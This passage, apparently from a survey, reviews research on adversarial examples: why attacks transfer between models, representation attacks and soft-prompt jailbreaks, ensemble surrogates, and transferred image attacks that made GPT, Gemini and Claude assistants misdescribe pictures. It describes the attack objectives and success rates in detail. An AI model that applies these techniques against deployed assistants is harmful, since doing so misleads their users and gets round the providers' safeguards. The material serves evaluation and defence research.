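*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that models rely on the same patterns because those patterns are really in the data. The paper defines a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows. Features that are useful but not robust help a model on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards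 only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

A very faint pattern can be highly predictive. Suppose 10,000 pixels are each 0.01 brighter than mid-grey on average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of 0.5 (one standard deviation) in each pixel. Any one pixel gives the right answer about 50.8% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 differences from mid-grey averages +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 50, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel in a cat picture by 0.02, the sum's average drops to −100 and its sign is wrong about 97.7% of the time. Another model trained on different pictures of cats and dogs would probably learn the same pattern, and the same change would fool it.

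To test whether adversarial changes contain real information of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues trained models on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They took a picture from the training set, such as a dog, and chose another label for it, such as "cat".
2. They made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary trained model answered "cat".
3. They added the altered picture to a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
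4. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection. One version assigned the new labels at random, and the other used a fixed rule, under which every dog might be relabelled as a cat and every cat as a ship.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary reduced-ImageNet pictures |
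|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The model trained under the fixed rule was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The fixed rule is the stricter test because the visible content always points to the wrong answer. A model that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call them cats, and would get almost every ordinary picture wrong. The trained model must therefore have learned from the changes that people barely notice.

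To connect this to transfer, the researchers made a fixed-rule training set using a ResNet-50 and trained five other network designs on it. The designs that learned more from the set, judged by accuracy on ordinary pictures, were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. Five designs are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that attacks transfer to models that learn the same fragile features.

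"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" found that changing only the training data could make a model less vulnerable. The experiment used an adversarially trained model to rebuild the training pictures so that they kept mainly the features that model relied on. A new model with ordinary training on these pictures was fairly accurate and noticeably more robust. When an ordinary model was used to rebuild the pictures instead, the new model was accurate but had almost no robustness. If vulnerability comes largely from the data, as these results suggest, a private model trained on pictures similar to public ones will probably share many of the weaknesses of public models, whatever its design.

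### Objections to the feature account

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and showed that training on them does not produce a good classifier. He concluded that some adversarial examples are faults of one particular model and have nothing to do with useful patterns in the data. This limits the claim that fragile features explain adversarial examples in general, though Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that such features were the only cause. It also supports the explanation of transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones that were no use for training a new model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that don't use fragile features "adversarial bugs".

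Another objection was that ordinary, visible features might have been added to the mislabelled pictures by accident. An adversarial change that moves a dog picture towards "cat" could also make it slightly more cat-like in ways that survive an attack. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed a way to measure this and found that a model could get some accuracy from such features when the labels were random, though Ilyas and colleagues describe the amount as small. The objection is weaker against the fixed-rule result, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong label.

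Goh also pointed out that the definition of a useful, fragile feature is too broad. A robust signal mixed with an uninformative pattern would qualify, because the mixture still correlates with the label and an attacker can overwhelm it by changing the uninformative part. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that attacks on such mixtures could not have taught the new models to classify ordinary pictures.

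Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new model may simply be copying the old one. The labels in the altered set record the old model's answers, and enough of those answers may be sufficient to reproduce it, much as Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates on a target's labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment also works when the two models have different designs, so the new one can't be copying the old one's weights. It could be copying the features the old model uses, which is what they claim happens. They added that training on Nakkiran's examples failed even though the labels on those examples also matched a model's answers.

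Robust and fragile features are probably less separate than this division implies. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarially trained classifiers were better surrogates than ordinary ones for both targeted and untargeted attacks. If transfer relied only on fragile features, they should have been worse, because they are trained to ignore those features. The paper's explanation is that the small patterns an ordinary network responds to usually come entangled with larger ones that people would recognise, so an attack that changes the larger pattern also changes the small one. This still attributes transfer to shared patterns in the data, but the patterns are less strange than the mislabelled pictures suggest.

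### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

All of these explanations concern changes to a model's input. An attacker who has the weights can also change the numbers the model computes partway through, its internal *representation* of the input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on representations usually don't transfer, even between models that behave identically. They use the same distinction to explain why altered images often fail to transfer between models that process both images and text.

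Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The surrogate turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and multiplies it by weights w to get a score, w·φ(x). The target stores the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are w′ = Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that can be reversed, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel:

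w′ · Q⁻¹φ(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The networks give the same score for every possible input, including every altered one, so an attack on the input affects both equally.

An attack on the representation adds a list of numbers δ to φ(x) directly. This changes the surrogate's score by w·δ and the target's by w′·δ, which are generally different. For example, suppose the representation has only two numbers, and the surrogate uses the first as its score and the target uses the second. Adding 2 to the first number raises the surrogate's score by 2 and leaves the target's unchanged.

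Gupta and colleagues calculated how much of such an attack's effect would transfer to the target if Q were a random rotation. The most effective change of length ε points along w and shifts the surrogate's score by ε·|w|. By the formula for two linear models, it shifts the target's score by ε·|w′|·cos θ. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so |w′| equals |w|, and the ratio of the target's shift to the surrogate's is cos θ.

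Since the rotation is random, w′ points in a random direction. If w lies along the first axis, cos θ is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's H coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/H. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)) when H is large. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, common among language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012. An attack that shifts the surrogate's score by 2 would shift the target's by an average of about 0.025 in size, and in the wrong direction half the time. The average size of the cosine halves each time H quadruples, but the chance that it exceeds any fixed value falls exponentially with H. By the bound in the paper, the probability that it reaches the 0.25 needed in the linear example is less than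 1 in 10⁵⁵.

Real networks don't compute identical functions, and they differ by more than a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes that the two models respond to inputs in the same way. Something like shared features in the data is still needed to explain why separately trained models come close to doing so.

They first tested the prediction on image classifiers. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. They then computed universal attacks that made the network mistake pictures from one category for another, and tried them on copies they had not used to make the attacks. Attacks on the input pictures worked about as well on the new copies, or slightly worse. Attacks on the representation worked on the original copies but had much lower success rates on the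 new ones. Of these, attacks at the first layer transferred best, possibly because the copies' representations had not yet diverged much. A larger budget made the representation attacks stronger on the original copies without improving transfer. Input attacks transfer more easily between copies with the same design and training data, so the experiment is better evidence of the contrast between the two types of attack than of how well input attacks transfer in general.

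For language models, the researchers used *soft prompts*. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and a soft prompt is a set of such lists that an attacker optimises directly, so it need not correspond to any text. The researchers optimised soft prompts of 80 lists to make a model comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models that use lists of the same length. They tested eight models in three size groups and repeated each attack five times. The soft prompts almost always failed on the other models. However, they were also unreliable on the models they were optimised for, with results that varied widely between repeats, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

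Soft prompts did transfer consistently between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues took one Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, trained it further on three different datasets, and saved copies along the way, for 13 models in total. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other copies as on the one they came from. The researchers also compared the representations of 100 text samples in each pair of models. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between related copies and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

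Gupta and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment, which compares how the samples are arranged relative to one another and ignores rotation. It was above 0.99 for the related copies, but as high as 0.99 for some independent pairs. Those pairs had arranged the samples in nearly the same way but pointed them in different directions, much like the two networks in the proof. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that representations become more alike as models grow, and speculate that attacks on representations might eventually transfer widely. By their own calculation, this would also require the representations to share an orientation.

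## Using several surrogate models at once

### Overfitting to a single surrogate

An attack computed on one model can depend on faults that no other model has. The risk grows the longer the attacker keeps improving the attack on that model, which may be why repeated steps beat a single step on ResNet-50 but did worse than a single step on VGG-16. This is *overfitting*, the same problem a classifier has when it trains on too few pictures, learns their accidental details and then does badly on new ones. In a transferred attack, the surrogate corresponds to the training pictures and the target to the new ones, so one remedy is to use more surrogates.

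*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) contains an example of such a fault. It plots the labels that five networks gave to altered copies of an anemone fish photograph. VGG-16 was right across a region of the plot except for a small hole, where it gave the wrong label. The other four networks had no such hole, so a change that lands in it fools only VGG-16. Holes like this may explain why very small changes, averaging less than 2 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, fooled the surrogate but seldom the other networks.

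### Four surrogates instead of one

The five networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers chose 100 photographs that every network labelled correctly and picked a target label for each that was far in meaning from the correct one. They altered the photographs using one network and tested them on the other four. The average change to a colour value (the root mean square) was about 23 steps, more than the Bard test's 16-step cap on any single value.

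Depending on the pair of networks, 61% to 95% of the pictures altered by untargeted attacks fooled the second network, far more than random noise did. Targeted attacks worked every time on the surrogate, but the second network gave the attacker's label for only 0% to 4% of the pictures. Larger changes did not help. One-step attacks usually missed the chosen label even on the surrogate, because a straight path away from a picture passes through few labels. In the plots around the anemone fish picture, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

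The researchers then attacked several surrogates together. For a targeted attack on k surrogates, the search looks for the altered picture x′ that minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_k p_k) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first surrogate gives to the attacker's label, and so on for the others. The weights α add up to 1, d is the distance between the original and the altered picture, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Suppose there are four surrogates with equal weights. A picture that gets a probability of 1 from one surrogate and 0 from the others averages 0.25, so the first term is 1.39. A picture that gets 0.7 from all four lowers the term to 0.36, which is better for the attacker. The formula doesn't require every surrogate to be fooled, though, since a picture that gets 0.99 from three and 0 from the fourth lowers the term further, to 0.30. In the experiments,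 the surrogates inside an ensemble gave the attacker's label for between 63% and 99% of the pictures.

The researchers attacked each network in turn, using the other four as surrogates. The table compares the results with those from a single surrogate, given as a range over the four possible choices.

| Network attacked | Attacker's label, one surrogate | Attacker's label, four surrogates | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates |
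|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 61–81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 62–87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 66–83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 79–81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 82–95% | 95% |

The untargeted comparison is cleaner than the targeted one, because the ensemble attacks did better with smaller changes, averaging about 17 steps instead of 23. The targeted ensemble attacks used larger changes, of about 30 steps. The difference in size probably explains little of the gain, since larger changes had not helped with one surrogate, but it makes the comparison less fair. The ensemble also helped less against some networks. When the target was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were closely related to it. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related surrogates, and they gave the attacker's label least often. An attacker who knows nothing about a closed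 model's design should probably expect results closer to those for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

The researchers also tried the pictures on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. This was a harder test than the ones Papernot and colleagues ran on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, because the researchers had not supplied the training data and did not query the service to build a surrogate. Clarifai also used its own set of labels. It mislabelled most of the untargeted pictures, whether they were made on VGG-16 or on an ensemble. It gave labels close to the attacker's target for 18% of the targeted pictures made on the ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16. It labelled an altered picture of a pug "sea seal" and "ocean", for instance, when the target was a sea lion. The researchers judged closeness by eye, and the ensemble pictures again had larger changes.

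Ensembles have since been used to test defences as well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for defence developers, recommends attacking a defended model with examples that fool several other models. It also suggests using the undefended version of the same model as a surrogate, because a defence that only hides the gradient often fails this test.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

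An invented example shows why extra surrogates help and why the benefit levels off. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all models share and a part of length 2 unique to that model. If all these parts are at right angles to each other, each gradient has length √(1 + 4) = √5 by Pythagoras's theorem.

The attacker averages the gradients of n surrogates. The shared part stays at length 1 because it is the same in each. The private parts point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and their average has length 2/√n. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's is therefore

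cos θ = 1 / (√5 · √(1 + 4/n))

| Surrogates | Length of private part left in the average | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 |

In the earlier example of two linear models, the transferred attack needed a cosine above 0.25. With the same margin, one surrogate isn't enough, but four are. If a direct attack would raise the target's loss by only twice the amount needed, the attacker needs a cosine of 0.5 and can't reach it with any number of surrogates. Averaging removes what is specific to each surrogate, but part of the target's gradient is specific to the target, and the surrogates contain no information about it.

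The benefit of averaging depends on how much the models share. The almost perpendicular gradients in the 2016 study suggest a smaller shared part. If the private part has length 10 instead of 2, one surrogate gives a cosine of about 0.01, 64 give 0.06, and the limit is 0.10. The attack is much weaker with one surrogate, but adding more can improve it by a larger factor. If the private part has length 0.2, one surrogate already gives 0.96 and the limit is 0.98, so adding more barely helps.

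In practice, the model-specific parts of different surrogates' gradients are not all orthogonal. Three ResNets probably share some quirks that other designs lack, and averaging the three leaves those quirks in place. This is one reason to expect attacks made on a varied ensemble to transfer better than attacks made on a larger ensemble of similar models.

### Other ways to avoid overfitting

Attackers can also reduce overfitting when they have only one surrogate. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers on transferred attacks and sorted the methods into six families, including ensembles. Momentum methods keep part of the direction of earlier steps so that the search doesn't settle in a local optimum found only in one model. Input-transformation methods compute the gradient on randomly resized or shifted copies of the picture, because a change that works only when every pixel lines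 up exactly is probably specific to the surrogate. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used shifting to attack models whose defences had resisted ordinary transferred attacks. Other methods, such as the one in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), target the features a network computes partway through instead of its final answer. Unlike the representation attacks that Gupta and colleagues found did not transfer, these methods change only the picture and use the surrogate's internal features just to choose the change.

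### Dozens of surrogates

Most ensemble attacks after 2016 used only a few surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the 2016 study, tested how much a larger ensemble helps an attacker. They collected 64 public image classifiers of many designs and made targeted attacks on ensembles of 1 to 64 of them. They altered 100 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, to make the models classify them as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird, then tested the images on classifiers outside the ensemble.

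The success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The fitted lines typically missed the measured rates by about 5 or 6 points. With small ensembles, the result varied a lot depending on which surrogates the researchers picked. The trend also held against classifiers with defences, including adversarial training and methods that clean up a picture before classifying it.

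This straight line can't continue indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%. If one surrogate gave 10% and every doubling added 10 points, the line would reach 100% at 512 surrogates. The paper's theory also points to a limit. If surrogates and targets were random draws from one population of models, the attack would approach the best possible attack on the population as a whole, and the remaining gap in average loss would shrink in inverse proportion to the number of surrogates. But an attack that is best on average can still fail on a particular model. Liu and colleagues also note that their classifiers don't meet the theory's assumption of independent draws, because all were trained on ImageNet.

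They found that simply averaging the gradients worked poorly for large ensembles. As they added surrogates, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero and the search stalled, which they call *gradient conflict*. In the invented example the average would shrink only to 1, the length of the shared part, so the real networks' gradients seem to have had very little in common at the points where the researchers measured them. Success still rose with more surrogates, but it followed a straight line only with methods that reduce the disagreement between gradients.

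Liu and colleagues then attacked six commercial assistants using 12 public CLIP encoders, which convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers that a program can compare. An attack counted as successful if the assistant's description mentioned the attacker's object. At a budget of 16/255, the success rate against GPT-4o was above 90%, the paper's headline figure, for cats, ships and birds, but 89% for deer and 52% for cars. Averaged over the five objects, the assistants' rates ranged from 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 86% for Qwen-VL Plus. At 8/255, the averages were between 32% and 58%. A stricter test, which also rejected pictures that looked badly distorted, gave success rates of just over 30% for most objects at 8/255.

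In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that adding surrogates helped less once the pool was large. They computed a universal attack, a single pattern that can be added to any image, with a budget of 12/255, and tested it on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used as surrogates. The relative fall in accuracy, averaged over eight image datasets, was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. From 1 to 16 surrogates, each doubling added about 5 points on average, but the last doubling added only 2. These figures don't isolate the effect of pool size, because the pools contained different encoders and the method used more of them at a time as the pool grew.

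The gains were also uneven across assistants that use such encoders to process images. Attacks made on one surrogate reduced the quality of image captions from BLIP2, an open model, by 18.9%, and attacks made on 64 reduced it by 64.1%. For MiniGPT-4, another open model, accuracy on a test of questions about pictures fell by 5.7% with one surrogate and by 4.0% with 64. Huang and colleagues also found that attacks made on convolutional surrogates transferred poorly to transformer encoders, although attacks made on transformer surrogates did transfer to convolutional ones.

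Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found that ensemble size made no difference among their near-identical copies of ResNet18. The two findings are compatible because input attacks transferred between those copies with little or no loss of effectiveness, so averaging had few quirks of individual models to remove.

An attacker can get past the limit on averaging by learning about the target. The method in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses the target's answers to adjust the weight given to each surrogate. Targeted success rose as the ensemble grew from 4 to 10 to 20 surrogates. Against one target it reached 96%, which the researchers describe as a 78% improvement on the first query, but this took 50 queries, all of which the provider would see.

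### Disputes over how to compare the methods

Researchers have published so many transfer methods that it is hard to tell which improvements are real. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, an early version of a study by Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues, found that papers often did not compare methods one-to-one under the same conditions, and that they reported how often an attack transferred without considering how visible the change was. A larger change usually transfers better, so a method may look superior only because it damages the picture more. The later version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and included Google's commercial image service.

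Halving the maximum size of the change to the input cut the average success of Liu and colleagues' attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 73% to 38%, with the same 12 surrogates.

The choice of targets can also inflate the results. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) noted that most papers had tested their methods only between convolutional networks, which share some biases because of their design. On a wider range of models, the ranking of the methods changed and no single adversarial example fooled all the popular models. The paper concluded that researchers had often overestimated transfer. Another benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), compared more than 30 methods and also warned that some earlier conclusions might not hold in practice. It describes itself as mostly complementary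 to a benchmark from the same period that focused on visibility, so these efforts seem to address different faults more than they disagree.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes stricter tests for transfer. The main test is untargeted and uses a budget of 4/255, so that visible damage is less likely to cause the errors. It also requires every model compared to have answered correctly on the unaltered picture. For targeted attacks, the paper keeps the usual 16/255, because most of the attacks it tried succeeded almost 0% of the time at 4/255. A high targeted success rate at 16/255 is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work with changes too small to notice.

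Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, object to relying on average success rates. An intruder trying to get past an airport's face recognition system needs to know whether one particular disguise will work, and even an 80% chance may be too risky. Katzir and Elovici argue that attackers without access to the system can't predict this, and that researchers have therefore exaggerated the threat.

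In their first experiment, the attacker knew everything about the target except its weights. They trained a digit classifier as the surrogate and 100 targets with the same design and training data, differing only in their random starting weights. They then made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images of digits and measured the share of targets that each version fooled. That share had a standard deviation of only 0.02 between versions of the same image, compared with 0.18 across all versions.

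This result arguably weakens their case, at least for such a well-informed attacker. If success depends mainly on the picture, an attacker could train several copies and see which pictures fool most of them. The experiment also changed each digit just enough to cross the surrogate's boundary, where transfer is least reliable. Their objection is stronger for an attacker who knows little about the target and gets only one attempt. An attacker who can fail with almost no consequence doesn't need to predict which picture will work, and can reasonably estimate the number of tries needed from the average success rate.

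## Altered images against closed multimodal assistants

Attackers can use pictures against a multimodal assistant in two ways. They can alter a picture so that the assistant describes it wrongly, as Bard did when it called a panda's face a woman's. They can also use a picture as a jailbreak, to make the assistant comply with a request it would refuse in plain text. An attacker who wants a picture misdescribed usually hopes to mislead someone else who relies on the assistant, such as a content moderator or a doctor, while an attacker with a jailbreak image is normally the assistant's own user.

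In some tests, attacks computed on open models have made closed assistants misdescribe most of the images. But researchers have mostly failed to find jailbreak images that transfer, even from one open model to another.

### Public image encoders as surrogates

Most open assistants that accept pictures have three parts. An image encoder processes the picture, a small network called a *projector* or adapter converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often reuse a public encoder instead of training their own. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of six open assistants, all of which have a CLIP-type encoder. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not disclosed the encoders in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

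Developers train CLIP's image and text encoders together on a very large collection of captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers and unrelated ones get different lists. The list for a picture therefore reflects what people would say it shows. An attacker who wants an assistant to mistake a dog for a cat can choose a picture t of a cat and search for the small change δ to the dog picture x that maximises

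cos( f(x + δ), f(t) )

Here f is the encoder, and δ must stay within the budget ε. If there are several surrogates, the attacker averages their cosines. The result still looks like a dog to a person, but its encoding is close to a cat's. The attack on Bard was an untargeted version of this.

This works on a closed assistant only if the same change has a similar effect on its encoder, which is a different network. That is plausible, because any assistant's encoder has to pick out the objects people would mention, and developers probably train their encoders on similar captioned pictures from the web. The providers haven't confirmed this, and the main evidence for it is that the attacks transfer. The changed encoding must also alter the answer after passing through the rest of the system. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes this separate condition in its definition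 of transfer.

Encoders can agree about what a picture shows while relying on different parts of it. Zhang and colleagues marked the fifth of each picture that mattered most to each model and measured the overlap, dividing the shared area by the combined area. It was between 0.10 and 0.16 for pairs of encoders, and 0.11 for a CLIP encoder and LLaVA, an open assistant that uses a CLIP encoder. The overlap expected by chance is also 0.11, since two fifths chosen at random would share about 4% of the picture and together cover 36%. So the surrogate seems to resemble the target more in what it recognizes than in which parts of the picture it uses.

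### The first tests on commercial assistants

Dong and colleagues also uploaded the 100 pictures from the Bard test to three other assistants and scored the answers in the same way.

| Assistant | Main object wrong | Refused | Wrong on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% | 0% | 4% |

Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four. Bing Chat's low rate is largely due to its refusals. It misidentified 26 of the 70 pictures it described, or 37%. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, gave vague descriptions of altered pictures instead of refusing them as Bing Chat did, which the researchers thought explained GPT-4V's higher rate.

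The altered pictures that fooled Bard when the researchers asked it to "describe this image" also fooled it when they reworded the request. This is consistent with the attack acting on the encoding of the picture, which doesn't depend on the question.

### Over 90% against OpenAI's models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) claim a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in the subtitle of *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They altered 100 pictures with a budget of 16/255, using three CLIP encoders as surrogates, and tried to make each assistant describe a specific different picture. This is harder than the goal in the Bard test, where any wrong object counted as a success.

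They judged success in two ways. For the main figure, they asked the same assistant to describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then had a language model score how similar the descriptions were, counting a score above 0.3 as a success. For the other measure, they wrote several keywords for each target picture by hand, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and used GPT-4o to check how many appeared in the assistant's description. They reviewed a fifth of those decisions themselves.

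| Assistant | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
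| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The subtitle's claim holds only for OpenAI's models and only on the most lenient measure. Even so, GPT-4o named at least half of what was in the attacker's picture 54% of the time, although a person would see a different picture. The rates against Claude models were less than half as high on every measure.

The rates also depended heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the similarity-based rate was 82% for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 4/255, it was 26%, 11% and 1%.

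The low rates for Claude don't show that its image processing is especially robust. Liu and colleagues' attack with 12 surrogates averaged 73% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same budget, though the assistant only had to mention one object, which is easier than matching a whole scene. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 80% against assistants including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, using a universal attack made on a single public CLIP model. The 80% is a maximum, so the typical rate could be lower. Together, these results suggest that some attacks that work on OpenAI's models work poorly on Anthropic's, but that others succeed.

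### The same attack under other judges

Wang, Luo and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' attack as a baseline for their own. They paired each of 100 ImageNet photographs with an unrelated caption, such as one about a man flying a kite. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the assistant's answer was wrong and, separately, whether it matched the attacker's caption. The table combines their results with those from the other two papers.

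| Attack and who tested it | Budget | What counted as success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' attack, tested by Li and colleagues | 16/255 | Attacker's description | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| The same attack, tested by Wang, Luo and colleagues | 16/255 | Attacker's description | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| The same attack, tested by Wang, Luo and colleagues | 16/255 | Any wrong description | 87% | 79% | 52% |
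| Wang, Luo and colleagues' own attack | 16/255 | Attacker's description | 79% | 67% | 26% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues' own attack | 16/255 | Any wrong description | 97% | 89% | 67% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues' own attack | 8/255 | Attacker's description | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own attack | 8/255 on average | Any wrong description | 80% | 67% | not tested |

The same attack at the same budget got the attacker's description from GPT-4o 95% of the time in one paper and 47% in the other. Part of the gap probably comes from the judges and part from the targets, since matching a specific sentence is harder than scoring above 0.3 for similarity to a picture's description. Wang, Luo and colleagues also stood to benefit from a weak baseline. At 8/255 the gap is wider, 82% compared with 4%. They ran the attack for fewer steps at that budget, but Li and colleagues found that the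 number of steps changed the success rate by only about ten percentage points on Gemini and Claude, so it's unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The providers ranked in the same order in both papers, with GPT-4o the easiest to mislead and Claude 3.5 the hardest. The percentages are much less reliable. An attacker who needs a particular description can expect a success rate closer to the lower figures, while one who only wants a wrong answer can expect a much higher rate.

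These changes can be less subtle than the word "imperceptible" suggests. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured the structural similarity between the altered pictures and the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. It was 0.89 at 8/255 and 0.75 at 16/255. In one of their successful attacks, Claude 3.5 described a cat near a window, as the attacker wanted, but also called the picture a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering", which might well make a reader suspicious.

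Failed attacks can also leave traces in an assistant's answers. Li and colleagues examined the descriptions the assistants gave when three older attacks failed. The share that used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" was 6% to 21% for GPT-4o, 11% to 29% for Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% for Gemini 2.0. A provider could in principle treat such answers as a warning sign, though ordinary blurry photographs would produce them too.

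### GPT-5.4 and the newer tests

The newest assistant in these tests is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues compared four untargeted attacks on it and on GPT-4o, with three CLIP encoders as surrogates and a multimodal model as the judge. They drew the pictures from a sample of 1,000 Flickr photographs. The budget limited the average change per pixel to 8/255, so their own attack could change some pixels by more than that.

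| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' 2023 attack, strengthened | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| Another encoder attack, from 2024 | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| A third encoder attack, from 2024 | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 80.0% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4 was no harder to mislead than GPT-4o, and for two of the four attacks it was somewhat easier. Any change OpenAI made to its image processing between the two models did not make it much less like the public encoders. Zhang and colleagues did not test any Anthropic models, and their only Google model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results don't show whether those companies' newer assistants have become harder to mislead.

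They also tried their attack on a medical task, asking GPT-4.1 to sort 100 chest X-rays into four diagnoses. It got 61% of the altered X-rays wrong. They don't report an error rate for the unaltered X-rays, and they note that two of the four diagnoses, lung opacity and COVID-19, are hard to tell apart. GPT-4.1 may therefore have made some of these mistakes without the attack.

All of these figures come from people who designed either the attack they were testing or a competing one. The figures may still be right, and the reruns confirm that attacks on public encoders often mislead GPT and Gemini models. But the risk would be much clearer if an independent group tested all the current assistants with the same images, budget and judge.

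### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

The altered images in these tests changed what an assistant said about the image. A jailbreak image instead makes a model likely to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers usually make one by computing gradients through the entire model, including its language model, and adjusting the pixels. Images seemed promising for this because, unlike text, they can be changed by small amounts. By 2024, adversarial text had already transferred from open language models to closed ones, so it was natural to expect jailbreak images to transfer too.

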